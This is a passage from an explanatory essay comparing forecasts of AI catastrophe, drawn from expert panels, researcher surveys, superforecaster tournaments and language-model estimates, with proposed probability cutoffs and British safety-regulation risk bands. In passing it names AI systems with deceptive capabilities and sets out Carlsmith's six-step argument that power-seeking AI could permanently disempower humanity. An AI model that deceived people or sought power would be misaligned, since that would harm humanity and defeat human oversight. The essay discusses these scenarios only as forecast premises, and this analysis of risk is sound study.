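Lewis's point that a fine enough division makes almost any risk look negligible also applies to time. Kosonen gives the example of extinction by an asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055, which is a different outcome from extinction an hour later. If a 10% risk of AI catastrophe is spread evenly over 74 years, the probability for each hour is about 1 in 6 million, below a cutoff of one in a million. The probability for each hundred-thousandth of a second is below even Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Kosonen concludes that no acceptable way of dividing up outcomes should lead people to ignore a total risk of 1 in 10. The division is misleading because a decision rarely affects just one of the pieces. A law that requires companies to test AI systems could prevent a catastrophe in any hour it is in force, so a legislator deciding whether to pass it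 should add up the risk over the whole time the law would have an effect.

For the same reason, two people deciding about the same house may need different figures. In a high-risk flood area, a buyer with a 30-year mortgage faces about a 1 in 4 chance of a flood during the mortgage, while someone renting the house for a month faces about a 1 in 1,200 chance.

Choosing a period is harder when a person makes the same small decision many times. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the chance of dying in a car at about one in a million per 500 miles, and about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. The chance per mile is about two in a billion, so a driver who considers each mile separately might never fasten her seatbelt, even if she thinks wearing one is sensible for a 500-mile journey. The post recommends adding up the risk before applying the cutoff to the policy of wearing a seatbelt. Pruss also suggests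 applying the cutoff to policies, so that small chances count if they recur often enough.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should choose with the whole series of their decisions in mind, and that over a long series all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximize expected value every time. If Zhao is right, adding up risks is a reason to give up the cutoff altogether. A defender of cutoffs can reply that some chances, such as Pascal's chance of being repaid by the mugger, stay tiny even after a lifetime of repetition.

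A period can also be too long. An asteroid risk of one in a million per century grows to 63% over 100 million years, and Kosonen notes that humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually. If people could choose any period, they could push any recurring risk above any cutoff. The period should therefore end when the decision stops making a difference.

For AI, nobody knows when that will be. Research done this year might affect systems built in 2030 or in 2080. The most practical convention is to take the total probability over the forecast's period and compare it with the cutoff as a plain number, as Kosonen does with risks over the next hundred years. The total still refers to a particular event under a particular condition, such as 10% by 2100 with rapid progress. If a decision's effects will outlast the forecast, the probability over their full duration can only be higher. If they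 will end sooner, a forecast for an earlier date is the right one to use. A law that expires in 2030 should be judged by the medians for that year, 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress, both of which are above 1 in 10,000.

An estimate has to be converted to a yearly figure only if the cutoff is yearly, as many safety regulators' limits are. The 10% forecast then becomes an average of 1.4 in 1,000 a year, but the risk in the worst years could be many times higher.

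## How likely is AI catastrophe according to surveys and expert panels?

In surveys and expert panels since 2023, median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, either by 2100 or with no set date, have ranged from about 2% to 25%. These estimates depend on who responds, how fast they expect AI to advance and how catastrophe is defined. All of these medians are above every cutoff proposed so far, though forecasts for the next few years are closer to the cutoffs.

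### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in rounds. Its members are AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

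| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), is the natural one to compare with a cutoff, because someone deciding today does not know how fast AI will advance.

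Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose safeguards.

They also disagreed about when AI counts as the cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any source by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main alternatives as separate dangers. Two forecasters who equally expect a nuclear war that AI helps start could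 therefore give different estimates of the risk from AI.

### AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, emailed about 18,500 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. The results appeared in a journal in 2025. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no date, except in a version given to some respondents that specified the next 100 years.

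*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the undated question. Their median answer was 5%, and high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A decision-maker who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean.

Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the same survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

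These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is an opinion about policy, which a researcher could hold whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or at 50%.

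### Smaller catastrophes

The MIT study of 272 experts gave higher figures for a much shorter period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then may revise their own. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel's highest average estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organizations and governments took no new precautions. The experts rated competition between developers or states as severe as dangerous capabilities, at an average of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With practical precautions, their estimates stayed above 10% for five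 of the 24 risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures should not be read as estimates of extinction, because a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single major hurricane can cost that much. Outcomes at the same level of the severity scale can also differ in how bad they are. Saeri and colleagues note that a permanent authoritarian regime, which is on the same level as one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million. The 24 probabilities can't be added together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps to build a biological weapon could fall under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

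The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035, which implies that the experts saw about a 31% chance of it by then. For 2050, the experts' 62% is about thirty times their 2% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

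### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for existential risk leaders asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full set ranged from 5%, which was also the AI researchers' median, to 95%.

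The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other dangers. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around.

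People who think the danger is negligible seldom work on reducing it, so the survey was likely to produce high estimates. Its results are good evidence of what people in the field believe, but they give a neutral observer little reason to agree.

### Language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. They therefore don't add 241 further opinions to those surveys.

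The Forecasting Research Institute also has a dashboard where four leading AI models estimate the probability that a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, their median estimate was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the human experts' unconditional forecasts for the same dates. These estimates may deserve weight because a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers are already known, so it can't test forecasts about 2100.

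### Selection and persuasion

Answers can depend heavily on who is asked, as a survey of an audience at Harvard University shows. In March 2026, people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event. They were asked the question from the researchers' survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

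Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The added instruction may explain some of the gap, but selection probably explains much of it. Before the event, 93% of these respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers' estimates can evidently change a lot in an evening, so a survey of the public may partly reflect the arguments people heard most recently.

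*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate between forecasters who were concerned about AI and others who were sceptical. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, and neither moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the most important short-term questions dividing them was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. They were closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Some of their disagreement was therefore about timing and about which harms count.

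### No record to check

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In response, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such estimates have no data behind them, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that people make them up. Later in the article, Shendruk describes Hubinger's estimate as a forecast for 2030, which shows how easily an estimate's time period gets lost.

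The critics are right that nobody can check these forecasts the way one can check a weather forecaster's, by collecting all the days with a 10% forecast of rain and counting how many were wet. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, and a few years without one will provide little evidence. If none happens by the end of 2030, that will favour a forecast of 0.3% over a forecast of 1% by odds of only 1.007 to 1.

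Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' record matters here because superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI risks roughly a tenth of the probability that experts did.

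Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasters who were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

Accuracy about benchmarks is more relevant to choosing between the panel's scenarios than to judging who is right about extinction. If AI keeps advancing faster than most people expect, the rapid-progress forecasts become the better guide, and the median expert's figure for 2100 rises from 5% to 10%.

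### Comparison with the cutoffs

The table compares the central estimates, as plain probabilities over their own periods, with Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Central estimate | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, slow progress | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.08% | 8 |
| Panel experts, no assumption | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.3% | 30 |
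| Panel experts, slow progress | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% | 200 |
| Panel experts, no assumption | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 5% | 500 |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | 500 |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 241 language models | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | 1,000 |
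| AI researchers (mean) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 16.2% | 1,620 |
| Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | By late 2030 | 21.5% | 2,150 |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% | 2,500 |

All of these estimates are above 1 in 10,000, and all but the first two are at least 200 times as high. They are 800 to 250,000 times as high as Lewis's cutoff of one in a million. For the period to 2100, even the slow-progress estimate of 2% is above Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1 in 64 (about 1.6%), the largest cutoff anyone has proposed.

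Forecasts for shorter periods are closer to the cutoffs, and some fall below them. The 2030 forecast that assumes slow progress is below Buffon's 1 in 1,000 cutoff for money, and the unconditional forecast is below d'Alembert's 1 in 128. The four models on the forecasting dashboard gave a probability of 0.01% for the next twelve months, which is exactly 1 in 10,000.

The 5% medians are also below 1/16 (6.25%). Subjects in Neugebauer's experiment seemed to neglect prizes less likely than that, but they were only pricing small gambles.

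Only someone who distrusts the surveys very strongly would get a probability below the smaller cutoffs. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that the researchers' median of 5% is about right, and thinks that otherwise there is no danger. Her probability is then 0.01 × 5%, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. To get below that cutoff, she would have to give the median less than a 1 in 500 chance of being right, and to get below a cutoff of one in a million, less than a 1 in 50,000 chance. The Harvard audience's answers were about ten times the researchers', but even a bias that large in the researchers' median would only reduce it from 5% to 0.5%, which is far above both cutoffs.

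The surveys are least informative about people who think the risk is tiny. A researcher who answers 0% may mean that extinction is impossible or that its probability is 1 in 10,000. The lowest option on the Harvard questionnaire was "under 5%", which covers both 4% and one in a trillion.

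## How low do the lowest credible estimates go?

The lowest estimates backed by detailed reasoning and a forecasting record put the chance that AI ends humanity between about 1 in 260 and 1 in 830 by 2100, and at 1 in a million by 2030. A few people give much lower estimates, and some answer zero.

A low estimate deserves weight if it specifies an event and a period, the forecaster gives reasons, and the forecaster or the method has a record that others can check. The claim that AI will not kill everyone specifies an event but no period or probability, so nobody can compare it with a cutoff.

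### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest collection of low estimates that meet these conditions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams over four stages, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good reasoning.

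The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who came closest to the others' answers scored highest. Rose Hadshar reports the medians for AI in a post written with the institute. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

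| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 is exactly one in a million, the lowest probability that Lewis says deserves ordinary treatment. Their figure for a catastrophe by 2030 equals Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Their forecasts for 2100 are much higher. The 0.38% risk of extinction is below 1 in 100 but nearly four times 1 in 1,000, and the 2.13% risk of catastrophe is above even Nicolaus Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 64.

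Forecasters who gave low numbers argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would gain little for the effort of reaching them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems.

The superforecasters did not treat these risks as negligible. They gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different threats to humanity. They also thought extinction by 2100 was about ninety times as likely to come from AI as from natural causes such as asteroids, and they put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.0043%.

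Some results suggest the true risk may be lower than the medians. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, just under 1 in 1,000. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

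The experts' higher figures may also partly reflect who took part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in discussions over four months, neither side materially changed the other's views.

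### The first accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster could predict an upheaval.

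Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%, but AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

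Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology, but superforecasters were closer. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. The same tendency may have biased their estimates of AI risk downward.

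Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. (One reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15.)

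Faster AI progress would raise the superforecasters' estimates, but not by enough to match the experts'. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a further question that assumed AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Experts who answered the same question gave 6%.

The check also didn't show which group is right about extinction. Forecasters who did well on the 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than those who did badly. The superforecasters' results in this tournament therefore don't justify preferring 0.38% to 3%.

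### Other panels of superforecasters

The sceptics in the institute's 2023 structured debate gave a lower estimate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their final median was 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and they spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the group that was worried about AI.

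The sceptics gave this estimate even though they saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They still expected the world to change slowly. They doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would have done more to change their minds. Many of them thought their own numbers worryingly high. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another called the overall risk "far too high considering the stakes".

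A low estimate can also depend on how the forecaster arrives at it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports forecasts that the company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters about Carlsmith's own argument. The argument has six steps, and the forecasters gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

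1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (80%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (90%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do (58%).
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (25%).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (5%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (40%).

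Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%, or 1 in 500, but the forecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. The two figures can differ because medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the whole, and because people estimating a later step often forget to assume that the earlier ones have come true. The last step is also partly a moral judgement about whether a future run by AI would be bad. Someone who is sure it would be bad can multiply only the first five medians, which gives about 0.5%.

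### Named sceptics

The lowest exact figure from a named sceptic is one in 5 million, from the philosopher David Thorstad. He was one of twelve reviewers whose comments appear in Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Thorstad gave 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98% for the same six steps, which multiply to about 0.00002%. He wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and he doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently.

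The estimate has a clear event, a date and reasons, but Thorstad has no forecasting record comparable to the superforecasters'. The estimate also depends heavily on two of its six numbers, the 0.1% and the 0.5%. If both were 5%, the result would be about 1 in 9,000, above Buffon's cutoff.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the *Reviews* laughed at Thorstad's figure and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone considering millions of possibilities must assign most of them a tiny probability.

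Most of the other reviewers were far less sceptical. Christian Tarsney, whose own cutoff is about one in a billion, gave 3.5%, which is 35 million times that cutoff. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%, but may have misread one of the steps.

Hadshar also lists an estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 from a writer named Fodor. At 1 in 200,000, it is slightly below Condorcet's cutoff.

Sources differ on the estimate of another sceptic, the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts it below 0.01%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes it as effectively zero. LeCun has declined to give an exact number but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. On Lewis's figures for asteroids, that would mean a chance of less than one in a million per century.

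In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated but gives no probability. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics but argues that nobody has shown it can keep improving itself without human direction. His argument could support a low estimate, but someone who fully agreed with it could still put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

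### What does an answer of 0% mean?

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least one in twenty answers to the undated extinction question was 0% or close enough to round to it. The survey's method makes it hard to tell what these people meant. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey team changed "<20" to 20 when cleaning the data, and discarded answers in words that they could not clearly turn into a number. If they applied these rules consistently, a researcher who typed "<1" was counted as 1%, and one who typed "negligible" was left out. A researcher who rounded 0.3% down to a whole number was counted as zero, so a recorded zero could stand for a probability above 1 in 1,000.

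The tournament's forecasters had more practice with small numbers. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that seven of 163 forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and that six of the seven were superforecasters. The lowest estimate above zero was about 1 in 100 billion. Roughly one forecaster in ten gave an estimate of about one in a million or less, counting the zeros.

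Since others in the tournament wrote very small numbers, a zero probably means much less than 1%. Grilo thinks these forecasters meant that the risk is astronomically low, not that it is impossible. If they meant exactly zero, then by the usual rules for updating beliefs no evidence could raise their estimate, and they would have to keep giving zero even while an AI was visibly taking control of the world's armies.

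A very low number in the data can also stand for a missing answer. The original data listed one of Good Judgment's forecasters as answering 0.01% to several questions. Carlsmith read the forecaster's written review and concluded that one of these entries meant "no answer" and another meant "less than 0.5%". The recorded 0.01% equals Buffon's cutoff, while 0.5% is fifty times higher.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a study connected with the tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a 100-fold reduction would have taken the superforecasters'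 estimate from 0.38% to about 1 in 26,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff.

The table compares the low estimates with the cutoffs.

| Who | Event and period | Odds | Position among the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of more than 10% of people by 2100 | 1 in 47 | Above all of them |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1 in 100 | Equal to Jacob Bernoulli's larger example |
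| Tournament superforecasters | Death of more than 10% of people by 2050 | 1 in 137 | Just below d'Alembert's 1 in 128 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 263 | Between 1 in 128 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Sceptics in the 2023 debate | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 1 in 833 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2050 | 1 in 3,333 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
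| Tournament superforecasters | Death of more than 10% of people by 2030 | 1 in 10,000 | Equal to Buffon's |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2030 | 1 in 1 million | Equal to Lewis's |
| Thorstad | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1 in 5 million | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion |
| Lowest tournament answer above zero | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 100 billion | Below Tarsney's, above Monton's |

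### The nontrivial probability gambit

People who defend work on AI risk often say that the probability of catastrophe is surely at least 1%, and that 1% is enough to justify the work. Thorstad calls this kind of reply the nontrivial probability gambit. In Reflective Altruism in December 2025, he objects that it assigns a substantial probability to a disputed claim without offering new evidence for it.

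Thorstad mainly argues that most bold claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because each is incompatible with countless alternatives. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If someone said the probability was "surely not below 1%", the right response would be to ask why.

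He adds that each use of the gambit makes the conclusion less likely. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's cutoff.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied that the 1% was only an illustration. He meant to warn against picking the most credible theory and calculating as if it were certainly true. He also denied that sceptics' starting assumptions are correct by default. He argued that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible before seeing the evidence, so whoever wants to change the other's mind has to give an argument.

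Low estimates need evidence as much as high ones do. Putting the probability at one in 5 million means being nearly certain that AI will not cause a catastrophe by one particular route before 2070. That kind of confidence can come from a long record, as it does with asteroids. There is no such record for machines more capable than people, so a sceptic needs other evidence, such as a reason to think they will be easy to control.

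The comparison with carols also works less well for AI catastrophe than for some of Thorstad's other targets, because the carols are one peculiar story, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways. The tournament's teams mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, among others. Even if each detailed story is very unlikely, their combined probability may not be very low.

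Thorstad's objection has more force against the claim that preventing a catastrophe would secure a vast future. That claim holds only if the danger is high now, falls to a tiny fraction of its present level within a few centuries, and stays there for perhaps a million years. But someone comparing the probability of catastrophe with a cutoff does not have to believe any of this, because the catastrophe could happen whether or not a long and safe future would otherwise have followed.

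### Averaging over doubt

A reader who is unsure which forecasters to believe should not adopt the lowest estimate. As with the AI researchers' median, any credence she gives to a higher estimate sets a minimum for her own probability. If she gives 5% credence to a model in which the probability is 2%, that minimum is 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

The table shows how little credence she would have to give three of the sceptical groups' medians for her own estimate to fall below a cutoff, assuming she puts the risk at zero if those medians are wrong.

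| Median she doubts | To get below 1 in 10,000 | To get below 1 in 1 million | To get below 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% (death of more than 10% of people by 2100) | Less than 1 in 213 | Less than 1 in 21,300 | Less than 1 in 21 million |
| 0.38% (extinction by 2100) | Less than 1 in 38 | Less than 1 in 3,800 | Less than 1 in 3.8 million |
| 0.12% (extinction or lasting collapse by 2100) | Less than 1 in 12 | Less than 1 in 1,200 | Less than 1 in 1.2 million |

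The argument also limits how far she can follow Thorstad. If she is 95% confident in his one in 5 million and gives 5% credence to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, her probability is about 1 in 5,300. That is nearly a thousand times his figure, although she thinks he is almost certainly right. (The two estimates describe slightly different events, so the result is only approximate.)

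Thorstad could object that this repeats the gambit, because the 5% needs a justification too. Without one, the argument would let the most extreme pessimist set everyone's minimum. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, so a reader who gave his view just 1% credence "to be safe" would end up with a probability of at least about 1%. The same reasoning would support giving some credence to the claims of Pascal's mugger.

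The credence must therefore depend on the evidence for each model. The superforecasters' median has much better support than the mugger's promise, because it comes from people who have forecast other things well, wrote down their reasons and, if anything, expected too little from AI. Giving it less than a 1 in 3,800 chance of being about right would be hard to justify. Less than 1 in 38 is easier to defend, for instance on the grounds that a question's wording affects the small probabilities people give, so a determined sceptic could still reach a figure below Buffon's cutoff.

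For the next few years, averaging in a higher estimate does much less to raise a low one. A reader who gives 5% credence to the tournament experts' 0.02% for extinction by 2030, and 95% to no risk at all, gets a probability of 1 in 100,000. If she gives the 5% to the superforecasters' figure, she gets 1 in 20 million, which is below Lewis's one in a million but fifty times Tarsney's cutoff.

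## Would AI catastrophe count as negligible or tolerable under safety regulation?

Safety regulators also use very low probabilities to decide which risks need attention, and most of the low estimates of AI catastrophe are not negligible by their standards. The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is about 50 times the yearly risk of death that Britain's safety regulator considers broadly acceptable for one person, and half the maximum it would normally let an industry impose on the public. The rules for accidents that kill many people at once are stricter. Extended to the whole of humanity, they put the limit near 1 in a trillion a year, and hardly any published estimate is that low. But those rules were written with chemical plants in mind, so it is doubtful how far they can be extended.

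### Three bands of risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by HSE, gives rough boundaries between the bands, based on a person's chance of dying in a year.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | The activity stops, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
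| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Whoever creates the risk reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action |

People may run a risk in the middle band for its benefits, but only if every reasonably practicable precaution is already in place. A precaution counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. To compare the two, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, and at more for kinds of death that people especially dread.

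HSE supports the figure of one in a million by comparing it with people's background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

Employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution against risks in the lowest band, so the band is not a cutoff. In the late 1990s the public's risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, inside the band, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heaters.

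An American rule on drugs for farm animals comes closer to treating a small risk as nothing. The law bans any such drug that causes cancer unless it leaves no residue in the food. *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines "no residue" to mean that an approved test detects none. The test must be able to detect the concentration that would give test animals a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer. A smaller amount therefore counts as no residue, which makes this a true de minimis rule.

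The American and British figures are both one in a million, but the American figure is for a lifetime and the British one is for a year. Spread over 70 years, the American figure comes to 1 in 70 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers a period about as long as a lifetime, and it is 3,800 times the American figure.

### Reactors and airliners

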